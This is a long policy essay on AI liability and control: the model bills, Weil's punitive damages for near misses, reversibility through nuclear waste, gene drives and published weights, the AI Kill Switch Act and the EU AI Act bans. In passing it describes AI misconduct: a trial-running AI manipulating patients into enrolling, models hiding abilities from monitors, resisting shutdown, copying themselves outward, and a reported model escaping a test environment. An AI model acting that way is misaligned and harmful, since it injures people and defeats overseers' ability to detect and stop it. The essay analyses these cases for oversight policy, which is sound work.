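In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, published a model bill for state legislatures. The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (Tsalidis, 2026) would declare by statute that the development, training and release of frontier models are abnormally dangerous. A judge would then not have to decide whether the danger that remains despite reasonable care is "highly significant", the rough estimate that the ordinary rule requires.

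The bill applies to companies that have carried out a training run of more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, a threshold that each state may change. Officials can check this figure, like tonnage under REACH, without knowing how dangerous the product is. The company must also control a model that works in at least two areas of human thought, such as language and planning, and is capable of causing a catastrophe. That capability is easy to establish after a catastrophe, but beforehand a company can only guess whether its model has it. Because the 10²⁶ threshold applies to the company, a large developer's smaller models could also count. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) instead applies the threshold to the model that did the harm.

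Any one of four outcomes counts as a catastrophe: 100 deaths, substantial injury or illness to 500 people, more than $1 billion of property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. Deaths and injuries can come from one event or add up over twelve months across all of a developer's models. Suppose 500 million people use a chatbot and one in five million of them dies in a year because of its medical advice. The developer would be strictly liable for those 100 deaths, just as it would be for a biological attack. If an accident killed 99 people and met none of the other thresholds, their families would have to rely on ordinary law.

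All the frontier developers that contributed to a model are jointly liable, so victims can collect the full sum from any of them. Suppose an attack does $3 billion of damage, and a court assigns 30% of the responsibility to the company that trained the original model and 70% to another large developer that retrained it. If the second company is bankrupt, the first must pay the whole $3 billion and is unlikely to recover the other's $2.1 billion. The first company therefore has a reason to care who builds on its model.

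This Act would exempt cloud providers, universities, ordinary users and businesses that merely use a model, though other laws would still apply to them. It would also void contracts that make customers cover a developer's liability. The Future of Life Institute argues that developers use such contracts to pass responsibility to small firms that can hardly test or repair the model. But the exemption would also cover a small firm that removes the safeguards from a published model, so the original developer would be the only defendant under the Act.

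Under the bill, a developer that publishes a model's weights is strictly liable for "reasonably foreseeable" catastrophes that the model or its derivatives cause within five years. Neither condition applies to other models. Tsalidis does not explain this difference. It is odd because a company can switch off a model on its own servers but cannot recall published weights. The foreseeability condition also brings back part of the problem that strict liability was meant to avoid, because a court must decide what the developer should have expected.

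The bill doesn't require insurance or minimum assets, or create a pool like the one for reactors. A developer worth $20 billion would therefore have the same incentive to prevent a $500 billion catastrophe as a $20 billion one. Joint liability helps only if another large developer contributed to the model.

An Illinois bill would instead limit developers' liability for similar harms. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026) reported in April that the bill would protect developers if they had not acted intentionally or recklessly and had published safety reports. The protection would apply above thresholds that include 100 deaths or serious injuries and $1 billion of property damage, so a developer that was merely careless would have more protection after the largest accidents than after smaller ones.

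### Other proposals and the EU's new rules

Representative Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on 7 October, according to Targeted News Service. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that the draft would make it easier for third parties to sue developers over harm done by their agents. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have a narrower bill about hacking, which includes both criminal and civil liability, according to Graham (2026) in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*. The SAFE AI Act draft also has a liability provision and would put government evaluators inside AI companies.

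New Jersey's A5607 would treat chatbots as consumer products. It would let the state fine companies $5,000 for each violation of its requirements, which include limits on how they use chat logs. The bill passed its first committee on 19 October by five votes to one, with one abstention, and was still before a second committee in mid-November (Giella, 2026, *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard*).

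| Text | Harm covered | When someone must pay | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute's model bill | Catastrophes above the thresholds | A frontier model caused the harm | Frontier developers |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Harm to third parties | The model did something unintended | Developers |
| CLAIM Act draft | Harm to third parties from AI agents | An agent caused the harm, even if the developer took reasonable care | Developers |
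| New Jersey A5607 | Injury to chatbot users | The chatbot caused the injury, even if the company took all reasonable care | Developers and businesses that offer the chatbot |
| Hawley–Murphy bill | Hacking by AI agents | The developer failed to set reasonable limits on the model's hacking skills | Developers and operators |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Injury to people, and damage to their private property or data | The product was defective and caused the harm | Mainly the manufacturer |

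The SAFE AI Act's condition that the action be unintended fits an agent that breaks into a company while doing an innocent task, but seems to exclude a model that helps a terrorist exactly as asked.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers products, including software and AI systems, that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. The victim must show that the product was less safe than people are entitled to expect, but doesn't have to prove carelessness. A court can order the company to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume that the product was defective or caused the harm, provided the victim shows that this is likely. The European Commission also proposed an AI liability directive to help victims sue over carelessness, but withdrew it in 2025.

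Two exceptions limit what the directive can do about unfamiliar dangers. A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless the member state has removed this defence. Where this defence remains, victims bear the losses that were hardest to foresee. The directive also exempts free and open-source software that its makers supply outside commercial activity, which may cover some published models.

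### Punitive damages for near misses

None of these texts deals with harm too large for anyone to pay for. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil proposes making developers pay earlier, after smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse. Courts would award punitive damages on top of compensation, based on the uninsurable risk the developer had created.

Weil gives the example of an AI system that runs a drug trial. It cannot recruit enough patients honestly, so it manipulates people into joining, and some of them suffer terrible side effects. Neither the developer nor the drug company wanted this. A more capable system that was equally willing to deceive might do far more harm, especially if it behaved well until it could escape human control.

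Suppose twelve patients sue and their injuries come to $6 million. The catastrophe that such a system might cause would kill a million people, which at $10 million per life is $10 trillion of harm. The developer and its insurers could pay at most $50 billion, so $9.95 trillion would go unpaid. If there are r near misses for every catastrophe, spreading the unpaid harm over those cases gives punitive damages of

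$$D = \frac{H - M}{r}$$

where H is the harm from the catastrophe and M is the most the company could pay. With 1,000 near misses per catastrophe, each near miss should cost the developer $9.95 billion in addition to the $6 million. A developer that expects to pay this has the same financial reason to prevent the catastrophe as if it could pay the full $10 trillion.

The method fails if near misses are rare. With only ten near misses for each catastrophe, the award would have to be $995 billion, about twenty times what the company could pay. Weil uses the same two ratios and accepts that ten would probably be too few to influence developers on the most extreme risks.

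### The probability the jury needs

The jury can count injured patients, but it must rely on an estimate of r, how many times rarer the catastrophe is than the near miss, because nobody has observed the catastrophe. The jury doesn't need to know how often either event happens, but r still depends on the catastrophe's probability, which was missing at the start. Suppose the two sides' experts agree about near misses but disagree about catastrophes by a factor of 250, as the sceptical and worried forecasters in Lohn's brief did. If the patients' expert puts r at 1,000, the developer's expert will put it at 250,000. The award would be $9.95 billion under the first estimate and about $40 million under the second.

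Weil acknowledges that courts would have to estimate the uninsurable risk, and he argues that technical safety researchers should prioritize developing accurate methods for doing so. Regulators would need similar methods to decide how much insurance a developer must carry, and insurers would need them to set premiums. This proposal doesn't help a court that hears the first case before the methods exist.

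Still, a jury is better placed to estimate the risk than a regulator is before release, because it can examine a real incident, with records of what the model did and what stopped it. Experts for both sides must also defend their figures under cross-examination, so the estimate is made openly. Developers respond to the award they expect on average, and random errors by juries would partly cancel out over many cases. With only a handful of cases, though, one mistaken verdict could bankrupt a company or persuade the industry that damages for the risk will be low.

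Such an award would also face legal obstacles. American courts normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and the US Supreme Court indicated in 2003 that awards of ten or more times the compensation will rarely be constitutional. The award in this example is more than 1,600 times the compensation. In 1993, however, the Court upheld punitive damages of $10 million in a case with $19,000 of actual damages, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much more harm. A legislature could remove the requirement of malice or recklessness, but only the courts can relax the constitutional limit.

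The Future of Life Institute's bill would not help with these cases, because twelve injured patients are far below its thresholds.

### Is negligence enough?

*Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 article by Ramakrishnan in the Yale Journal on Regulation, gives a qualified defence of negligence as the main basis for AI liability. The same model can be a chatbot, a tool or an agent, and a flexible duty of care can adapt to each use. Ramakrishnan would strengthen negligence law with a "malfunction doctrine". If a model did something closely resembling a crime, or clearly failed to perform as safely as people could expect, the victim could take the case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness.

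The usual reply is that courts ask narrow questions about care. After a road accident, a court asks whether the driver was drunk or speeding, not whether the trip was worth the danger to others. Likewise, the Institute for Law & AI expects courts to ask whether an AI company used well-established safety techniques, but not whether it should have built the system. If the best available techniques are inadequate, a developer could use all of them, cause a disaster and owe nothing. Technology-based standards for toxic air pollutants had a similar weakness. The malfunction doctrine would help when an agent misbehaves, but probably not when a model follows a criminal's instructions.

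Supporters of negligence also argue that it produces better information. A negligence trial examines what the company knew and how it responded, which shows other developers what the law requires. A strict liability trial can end once the victim has proved that the model caused the harm. But outsiders may never obtain the evidence for a negligence trial. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and Sonsayar, 2025) argues that secrecy at many AI companies makes it hard to verify safety claims or establish liability, and proposes that developers keep systematic safety documentation.

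Ramakrishnan's more serious worry is that the prospect of any lawsuit discourages developers from investigating and disclosing new risks. Under negligence, an internal memo warning of a danger can help prove that the company was careless. Under strict liability the memo matters less, because the company must pay whether or not it was careless, but the company still has a reason not to keep records that connect its model to the harm. Punitive damages for near misses would make this problem worse. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all disclosed incidents that outsiders might never have traced to them. If each disclosure could lead to a $10 billion award, the companies would have a strong reason to stay silent.

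A duty to report incidents would reduce this problem if the penalty for not reporting were heavy enough. On 9 October the White House's Super Intelligence Force told developers to disclose incidents immediately, but Eastland notes that it did not specify any consequences for failing to do so. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (2025) describes an alternative: granting immunity to companies that accept outside audits and disclose their practices. The government would learn more, but victims would lose their claims and developers would have less reason to fear an accident.

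Ramakrishnan concludes that no liability rule can solve the problem and that independent experts or officials must check developers' work beforehand. The case for strict liability over negligence seems strongest when an AI agent misbehaves, because outsiders have done nothing wrong and the developer knows the most about the system.

### Misuse and published weights

Strict liability for misuse can discourage useful products as well as dangerous ones. Suppose a model earns its developer $2 billion and gives the public $10 billion of benefits that the developer can't charge for, such as better medical research. Criminals use the same model to do $3 billion of harm. The model leaves society $9 billion better off, but a developer that had to pay for all the harm would lose $1 billion and withdraw the model. A court applying a negligence standard could take the wider benefits into account.

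Weil replies that if a model's benefits exceed its risks, developers and their customers should be willing to cover the cost of liability through higher prices. That is true only if the customers receive most of the benefits. The Institute for Law & AI argues, much as Shavell does, that without strict liability companies will do too much of a risky activity. But companies do too little of an activity when others receive much of the benefit, and strict liability does not correct that. A subsidy could, or lawmakers could limit strict liability to catastrophes, as the Future of Life Institute proposes.

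Developers of open-weight models would be the most exposed to strict liability. They may earn nothing from people who download the weights, and they cannot monitor those people or cut them off. Under the Institute's bill, a company could therefore take on five years of liability for a model that brings in no revenue. Supporters can answer that a developer has little to lose if it is confident that its model cannot contribute to a catastrophe. The objection is still strong, because a developer that can neither rule out a catastrophe nor find insurance would probably stop publishing its most capable models.

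Whether that would make anyone safer depends partly on foreign developers. Weil notes that courts may struggle to collect from a foreign developer with few assets in the country where the harm occurred. American companies might stop publishing weights while foreign rivals continued. Criminals could then still download a powerful model, but victims would have nobody to sue.

### Proving what the model caused

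Victims would still have to prove causation, as residents near Three Mile Island had to. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that someone whose bank details are stolen may never learn that the thief used AI. Even when the model is known, how much it contributed may be unclear. If a terrorist consulted two rival chatbots, several textbooks and a chemist before building a weapon, a court would have to decide, for each chatbot, whether the attack would have succeeded without it. Joint liability in the Future of Life Institute's bill applies only to companies that worked on the same model or its predecessors, so it wouldn't help victims who can't tell which rival's chatbot made the difference.

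Disclosure rules and presumptions like those in the EU directive are the best available response. They work reasonably well for a model that runs on the developer's own servers, where the developer can record what people asked and what the model did. If the weights are published, the only records may be on the attacker's computer.

### Which harms liability can reach

Liability works best when the victim can be identified, the model can be traced and the developer can afford to pay. The attack on Hugging Face meets all three conditions, and so do many injuries to chatbot users. These harms also happen often enough for insurers to learn what they cost.

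For some serious harms, nobody has a good legal claim. Weil's examples include election interference and misinformation, which affect a whole society without injuring any one person in a way a court would recognise. He also describes a company that publishes details of its system, leading rivals to rush out careless products. If a rival's model then hurts someone, the victim can't realistically sue the company that published the details. Liability also has less influence on governments that use AI, because the law often shields them from lawsuits and officials care more about politics than about damages.

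Strict liability can address large catastrophes only if the company could pay for them or if smaller accidents of the same kind come first. Near misses seem fairly likely for cyberattacks, since many attempts will fail or do limited damage. They are much less likely for a model that hides its aims until it can succeed. After human extinction, there would be no court, plaintiff or defendant. Weil would consider requiring approval before release, as for drugs, if there were strong reasons to think that near misses were unlikely. Somebody would have to make that judgement before the catastrophe, without knowing how many near misses to expect.

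## Nuclear waste, gene drives and AI models: steps that can or cannot be undone

Liability can make a company pay for a disaster only after it has happened. A reversibility requirement applies earlier, by ruling out steps that nobody could stop or undo in time. French law imposes one on the deep storage of nuclear waste. Engineered genes that spread through wild animals could hardly meet such a requirement, and whether an AI model can meet one depends on how its developer releases it.

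### The value of keeping a choice open

Suppose a government is considering a dam that would flood a valley. If it waits, it can still build the dam in ten years, but if it builds now, it cannot restore the valley. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that this asymmetry can justify waiting even if the dam's expected benefits exceed its costs. The economist Claude Henry published a similar result the same year. The OECD defines "quasi-option value" as the value of the information people gain by delaying an irreversible commitment. Delay has this value only if the outcome is uncertain and people can learn more about it in the meantime.

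Suppose a product brings benefits of 10 this year. Next year it will bring another 10 if it is benign, or do 100 of damage if it is harmful. The probability that it is harmful is p, and everyone learns whether it is harmful at the end of the first year, whether or not the product is on sale.

| Option | Expected value | p = 1% | p = 15% | p = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release it irrevocably | 20 − 110p | 18.9 | 3.5 | −35 |
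| Wait a year, then release it if benign | 10 − 10p | 9.9 | 8.5 | 5 |
| Release it now, recall it if harmful | 20 − 10p | 19.9 | 18.5 | 15 |
| The same, but keeping the product recallable costs 2 | 18 − 10p | 17.9 | 16.5 | 13 |
| Release it now, but 30 of damage occurs before the recall | 20 − 40p | 19.6 | 14 | 0 |

At 15%, irrevocable release would pass a simple cost-benefit test, because its value of 3.5 is above zero. Waiting is worth 8.5, and all of that value comes from learning. If nobody learned anything during the year, releasing the product at the end of it would be worth −6.5.

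If recall were free and perfect, recallable release would be at least as good as irrevocable release and better than waiting, whatever p is, so a regulator would not need to estimate p. But a recall system usually costs something. If it costs c, recallable release is better than irrevocable release only when p is greater than c/100. At a cost of 2, the threshold is 2%, so the worried forecasters in Lohn's brief, who put the probability of catastrophe at 25%, would pay for the recall system, and the sceptics, who put it at 0.1%, would not. At a cost of 0.05, both groups would pay. Officials therefore still need to estimate p, but only well enough to tell whether it is above or below the threshold.

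The choice between recallable release and waiting still doesn't depend on p, so lawmakers who have already ruled out irrevocable release can make it without estimating that probability. Recallable release is better whenever the recall system costs less than 10, the benefit lost by waiting.

This changes if some of the damage comes before the recall. If that early damage is 30, recallable release is better than waiting only if p is below one third. If it is 10 or less, the first year's benefits are at least as large as the damage, so recallable release is at least as good as waiting, whatever p is. If all 100 of the damage comes before the recall, the recall prevents none of it.

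### French nuclear waste and the hundred-year rule

France plans to store its most dangerous nuclear waste in a layer of clay 500 metres below ground near Bure, in the east of the country. The project, called Cigéo, would hold about 83,000 cubic metres. The Conseil constitutionnel's *Commentaire Décision n° 2023-1066 QPC du 27 octobre 2023* (2023) explains that this waste makes up about 3% of the volume of French radioactive waste but more than 99% of its radioactivity. A 2006 law requires the storage to remain reversible for at least 100 years. The government justified this requirement by the precautionary principle, saying later generations should be free to decide how to manage the waste.

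In 2016 Parliament defined reversibility as the ability of successive generations either to continue with the project or to reconsider earlier choices and manage the waste differently. Andra, the national radioactive waste agency, must build the site gradually, keep its design adaptable and its operation flexible, and be able to retrieve packages already stored. The site would start with a pilot phase, in which every package must be easy to retrieve and Andra must test retrieval. Parliament would then have to vote before full operation could begin, and only Parliament could authorise permanent closure.

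These rules replace a probability with something engineers can test. *L’évaluation de la demande d’autorisation de création (DAC) de Cigéo* (Amblard and Salmon, 2026), a parliamentary report from June, describes what retrieval would involve. The narrow tubes that hold high-level waste are each more than 100 metres long and must withstand slow squeezing by the surrounding clay for over a century. Robots need enough space to grip each package, and may first have to clean corrosion off it. The rails and machinery must also still work.

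Amblard and Salmon put the project's total cost at €37 billion, up from €25 billion in 2016. *Cigéo reçoit un avis favorable, mais pas encore l’autorisation de création* (2026), from the news digest Yaktu, gives €33.36 billion. Only part of this cost comes from reversibility, which requires stronger tubes and a century of maintenance. To judge whether reversibility is worth the money, one would need some idea of how likely later generations are to want the waste back. Parliament instead treated later generations' freedom to choose as worth protecting in itself.

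Keeping the site reversible also adds safety risks. The clay works best once Andra has sealed the site and nobody has to maintain it. Until then, staff must ventilate some of the tunnels because the waste gives off hydrogen, which can explode. They must also prevent fires in packages that contain bitumen, which Andra says could not burn after closure because there would be no oxygen. Retrieving a package would expose workers to radiation, and they might drop or damage it. Because a reversible site depends on a century of competent care, Andra has promised the safety authority a study of what would happen if people abandoned the site while it was still open.

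The option to retrieve the waste also expires when the site closes, around 2150 on the present timetable. Andra doesn't expect to store the first high-level packages until 2080, and could retrieve a package that arrived in 2140 for only about ten years. A slow leak through the clay would probably become noticeable long after that. The hundred-year rule is useful if engineers develop a better treatment or find an early defect, but it offers little protection against a slow leak. Environmental groups objected that the law leaves later generations unable to change course after the guaranteed period, but the Constitutional Council upheld it in 2023.

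An older French site, StocaMine, lost its reversibility much sooner. It opened in a former potash mine in Alsace and began taking toxic industrial waste in 1999, with a promise that the storage would be reversible. Deliveries ended after a fire in 2002, when the mine held about 44,000 tonnes. The salt was slowly closing in around the waste, and workers removed only about 2,000 tonnes before the government decided to seal the rest in place. Cigéo's retrieval tests are meant to prevent a similar failure, but a test in the first few years can't show that the equipment will work a century later.

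Cigéo still has no construction permit. Andra applied for one in January 2023, and the nuclear safety authority has since issued a favourable opinion, according to World Nuclear News' *Regulator approves safety case for French repository*. A public inquiry that closed on 16 July 2026 drew 3,166 contributions. nuclear-news' *Cigéo Nuclear Waste Project Receives Favorable Opinion With Two Reservations* (2026) reports that the inquiry commission supported the project, with reservations about parliamentary oversight and reversibility. According to Yaktu, the commission wants Parliament to have more control over the pilot phase and the regular reviews of reversibility. The government could grant the permit in 2027, and Andra hopes to store the first waste around 2050.

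Some people still want an option that would be easier to undo. In March 2026, France's public debate commission asked the safety authority to study long-term storage of high-level waste just below the surface during the reversibility period (CNDP, 2026).

### Gene drives

Nuclear waste tends to stay where people put it, whereas a gene drive is engineered DNA that spreads through a population by itself. An animal with one copy of a gene variant normally passes it to half of its offspring, but a drive copies itself onto the matching chromosome. More than 90% of the offspring can then inherit it, according to GeneBites' *Decoding Life* (2026). Some researchers want to use drives to reduce the number of malaria mosquitoes. Others want to make the mosquitoes unable to carry the parasite, an aim Dickson Lwetoijera of Tanzania's Ifakara Health Institute describes in allAfrica's *Tanzanian Researchers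 Adopt Gene Drive Technology As a Promising Tool Against Malaria* (2026).

The speed of a drive follows from simple arithmetic. Let q be the share of the relevant chromosomes in a population that carry it. Suppose mosquitoes with one copy pass it to 95% of their offspring, and the drive doesn't harm them. The share in the next generation is

$$q' = q^2 + 2q(1-q)\times 0.95$$

If a gene drive's share starts at 1%, it reaches 22% after five generations and 99% after ten, which is about a year for malaria mosquitoes. An ordinary gene with no effect on survival would stay around 1%. Real drives often spread more slowly, because they weaken their carriers or because mosquitoes evolve resistance.

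An accidental release could start the same process. In a stable population each adult leaves two surviving offspring on average, so a mosquito with one copy of this drive leaves an average of 1.9 carriers. If the number of offspring varies at random around that average, a single escaped mosquito has about a 77% chance of starting a lineage that keeps growing, and with five mosquitoes the chance is over 99%. Laboratory mosquitoes would probably do worse in the wild, but Charleston Noble and colleagues used more detailed models in *Current CRISPR gene drive systems are likely to be highly invasive in wild populations* (2018) and found that even a fairly inefficient drive would probably spread after a small release, and would reach neighbouring populations if a few animals moved between them.

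Researchers have therefore designed drives that should limit their own spread. In a split drive, the copying enzyme comes from a separate piece of DNA that is inherited normally, so the drive stalls as that piece becomes rare. A daisy-chain drive links several such pieces. Each helps the next to spread, and the population loses them one by one. A threshold drive spreads only if carriers make up a large enough share of the population, so people could remove it by releasing many ordinary mosquitoes. These designs are safer to test, but they usually require larger or repeated releases, which removes much of a drive's cost advantage.

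In 2014, Kevin Esvelt and colleagues proposed undoing a full drive by releasing a second drive that cuts out the first and replaces it. This "reversal drive" would leave some engineered DNA behind. If scientists noticed a problem after ten generations and the reversal drive spread as fast as the first, the problem would last for about twenty generations. Michael Vella and colleagues found in a 2017 modelling study that the reversal might never finish, because the two drives and the natural gene could persist side by side. A reversal drive also can't bring back a population that the first drive has wiped out.

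Governments have been cautious even about engineered mosquitoes that carry no gene drive. In August 2025 the research consortium Target Malaria released such mosquitoes in a village in Burkina Faso, and the government suspended the project within two weeks. That October, members of the International Union for Conservation of Nature narrowly rejected a moratorium on releasing genetically engineered wild species and adopted a policy of judging each case individually. *Malaria control*, a SciDev.Net article updated in November 2026, describes gene-drive research as nearing Africa and raises the question of who will control its risks.

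Think Global Health's *As Malaria Spreads, Africa Needs Data on Gene-Edited Mosquitos* argues that countries need evidence to weigh the benefits of gene drives against the risks. Cage experiments and computer models can provide some of it, but the most relevant evidence would come from an outdoor release, and a full drive may spread beyond the area of a small trial. Staged licensing would therefore have to begin with a self-limiting design. A trial of that design could show much about how the mosquitoes affect other species, but less about how far a full drive would spread.

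### Which AI models can be withdrawn

Many developers run their models on servers they control. Users send requests over the internet but never receive a copy of the model, so the developer can withdraw it from everyone at once. This is why US export controls could take two Claude models offline in June 2026.

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up this control. The weights are a file of numbers. For a model with a trillion parameters, stored at half a byte each, the file takes up 500 gigabytes and fits on an ordinary hard drive. Running such a model requires expensive hardware, but anyone with the hardware can run it without contacting the developer, and can retrain it to remove its safeguards. In early 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and somebody posted them publicly about a week later. Meta asked websites to remove them but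 could not delete the copies people had already downloaded.

An incomplete recall of an ordinary product can still be worthwhile. If a drug company recovers 99% of the packets of a dangerous medicine, it prevents most of the remaining harm. But if 10,000 people download an AI model and 9,900 delete it at the developer's request, the other 100 can still give copies to anyone. People who plan to misuse the model are also the least likely to delete it. The Future of Life Institute's model legislation would make developers liable for published weights for five years, which might discourage publication but would not make it possible to recall a model already published.

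The option-value argument favours offering a model on company servers first and deciding later whether to publish its weights. In the meantime, the public could use the model and the developer could learn how people misuse it. Waiting is less useful if a rival publishes an equally capable model first. Published weights also have the advantage that users don't depend on a company that might withdraw the model without good reason.

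A model on a company's servers becomes just as hard to withdraw if somebody steals its weights or if it copies itself to an outside computer. The developer may not know that the copy exists. How reliably a developer can promise to withdraw a model therefore depends on how well its weights are secured.

A model can be hard to withdraw once the public depends on it, even when the developer controls every copy. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it introduced GPT-5 in August 2025, but restored it for paying customers within days because so many complained. If hospitals or power companies relied on a model, switching it off could endanger people. If withdrawal in the earlier example caused damage of 60, recallable release would be worth 20 − 70p, which is better than waiting only if p is below about 17%. If withdrawal caused damage of more than 100, it would be worse than leaving the harmful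 product in use.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July to ensure that developers can switch their models off. The bill covers AI systems whose development used more than $100 million of computing power. It would apply to companies that offer such a system through a hosted service or similar interface and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency would settle the details of which companies, models and incidents the bill covers, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

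Each company would have to be able to stop its model from running, cut off all users, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. The company would have to report an incident within 15 days of learning of it. The secretary of homeland security would also have to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing the model, disabling one of its abilities or moving users to a backup system.

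The secretary could order a company to act after finding that one of four kinds of incident had occurred outside testing:

- The model, or someone else, interfered with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- The model did something unintended that killed at least 10 people or did at least $100 million of damage.
- The model hid an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown system.
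- The model pursued a goal that its developer or operator had not intended.

A company could go to court and could also ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but that request would not suspend the order. Under Anthropic's draft bill, by contrast, a model would stay available while the government tried to persuade a judge.

The secretary could use the emergency power only in response to an event, so would not need to estimate the probability of a catastrophe. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) describes the power more broadly, as covering systems that "can cause catastrophic harm", but under the bill's text a dangerous ability alone would not justify an order. The milder measures could apply on evidence of a "credible risk" of an incident, which does require a rough judgement of probability.

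Mark Beall of The AI Policy Network, which supports the bill, compares the switch to brakes that allow a car to go fast. The earlier example supports this comparison, because a cheap and reliable recall makes immediate release better than waiting. But the bill can't guarantee a reliable recall.

A company can only stop a model on computers it controls. The bill doesn't cover a developer that publishes weights without also offering the model as a service, and a developer that does both could switch off the model only on its own servers. When updating the definitions, the secretary must consider how companies make weights available, but new definitions can't give a developer control over other people's copies. When Lieu urged Congress to pass the bill by the end of the year, he pointed to hacks by "advanced closed-weight models" (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed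 this year*, 2026).

The exception for testing is another weakness. Lieu's office justifies the bill partly by citing the attack on Hugging Face, in which an OpenAI model escaped from a test environment. OpenAI could argue that the attack happened during a structured test, while the government could reply that the test ended when the model escaped. The bill also covers technology that a company makes available to others, so it seems to leave out models that only the company's own staff use. Congress could easily fix both with clearer definitions.

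Somebody also has to notice the harm in time. If a model successfully hid its actions, the secretary would have no incident to cite. Even after discovering one, the secretary must consult two other officials before issuing an order, though a company can act sooner on its own. A cyberattack may do most of its damage before the order, just as the harm in the example comes before the recall.

Finally, the fines may be too small for the largest companies. A company that defied an order would pay up to $20 million a day, but a model that earns $20 billion a year brings in about $55 million a day. The government could also ask a court to enforce the order, which would probably matter more than the fine.

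### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the broader problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A new technology is easy to control, but nobody yet knows enough about its harms to decide what to control. By the time the harms are clear, so many people and businesses rely on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

At first, manufacturers could fairly easily have chosen a refrigerant other than chlorofluorocarbons, but by the time governments agreed to restrict these gases in 1987, refrigerators, air conditioners and many factories depended on them. The worldwide phase-out succeeded despite starting late, but it took until 2010, and scientists do not expect the Antarctic ozone hole to close until around 2066.

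Collingridge's dilemma weakens the case for waiting. The earlier example assumed that people would learn after a year whether the product was harmful, even if it was not on sale. If they can learn this only by using the product, then at a 15% probability of harm waiting is worth nothing, while irrevocable release is still worth 3.5. Waiting makes sense only if research in the meantime can help show whether the product is harmful.

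Collingridge recommended choosing technologies whose mistakes people can detect and correct cheaply, and keeping alternatives available. For AI, a regulator could require hospitals and power companies to keep a backup that works without their main model, practise switching to it every year, and report how long the switch took. Officials can measure this time without knowing how likely a shutdown is, but they would still have to decide how long is acceptable.

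The dilemma doesn't explain every late response. British factory inspectors reported in 1898 that asbestos dust was harming workers, and governments could have acted on that warning decades before the industry reached its peak. A recall system would not have helped if nobody was willing to use it.

### Delay can be irreversible too

Waiting can also cause irreversible harm. Malaria killed about 610,000 people in 2024, most of them young children in Africa, and if a better method of mosquito control arrives ten years late, the deaths it could have prevented in those years can't be undone. Malaria Consortium's *Africa* (2026) quotes the view that insecticide resistance is the main reason progress against malaria has stalled since 2015. Rosen argues in *Mosquitoes are a choice* that the technology to eradicate mosquito-borne disease already exists and that people need the courage to use it.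 Adalja criticises a new plan to halve malaria in the Americas by 2030 in *The Mosquito Man Was Right* (2026) because the plan doesn't mention gene drives or two other methods of suppressing mosquitoes.

This objection is correct, and it means the decision depends on the probability again. In the example, waiting beats irrevocable release only if p is above 10%, because waiting gives up 10 of benefits. If the first year's benefits were 60, the threshold would be 60%. A regulator that has to choose between those two options must compare the likely harm with the benefits lost by waiting.

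But the two losses may differ greatly in size. A year's delay loses one year of benefits, whereas an irrevocable mistake can cause harm every year afterwards. For gene drives, the deaths from malaria are certain and the ecological harms are mostly speculative, so there is a strong case for testing self-limiting designs soon instead of waiting.

The benefits lost through delay are a weaker objection to restricting the publication of frontier model weights. A developer can offer the model on its own servers while it studies the dangers, so the public would still receive much of the benefit. Researchers who need to inspect or modify the weights would lose more, but the developer could give some of them supervised access.

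## The EU AI Act's bans: rules that do not weigh probabilities

A rights-based rule, unlike a reversibility requirement, can forbid a step that is easy to undo and useful to most people if it would wrong somebody. The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, combines a few rules of this kind with many that depend on estimated risk. The first bans have applied since February 2025, but the main duties for high-risk systems will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

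### Two methods in one law

The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, according to the current text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A company that sells a "high-risk" system, such as one that ranks job applicants, must use this definition to estimate the risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. It must reduce those risks until it judges the remainder acceptable, and test the system against "probabilistic thresholds" that it set beforehand. The Act does not specify what level of risk is acceptable.

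Article 5 instead lists practices that are illegal in the EU. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) put them in a category called "unacceptable risk", but justify the bans on the ground that these practices violate fundamental rights "by their inherent nature", rather than on a calculation of risk. Lawmakers presumably considered likely harm when they chose what to ban, but a company can't defend a banned practice by showing that its own version is unusually safe.

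The bans apply to selling, supplying and using AI systems. They do not cover research and testing before a system reaches the market, or systems that are exclusively for military or national security purposes.

### What an authority has to prove

Suppose a welfare agency uses AI to score how likely each claimant is to commit fraud, based partly on the nationality of the claimant's spouse and the claimant's behaviour on social media. The European Commission gives a very similar example of illegal social scoring. To prove a violation, an authority must show that the system evaluated people over a period of time by their behaviour or personal characteristics, and that the score led, or could lead, to worse treatment. It must also show either that the data came from an unrelated part of people's lives, or that the treatment was unjustified or disproportionate.

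The authority does not have to show that any claimant lost money, because an extra inspection counts as worse treatment. It also does not have to prove unlawful discrimination, prove that the score was the only reason for the inspection, or estimate how many honest people the system wrongly flags.

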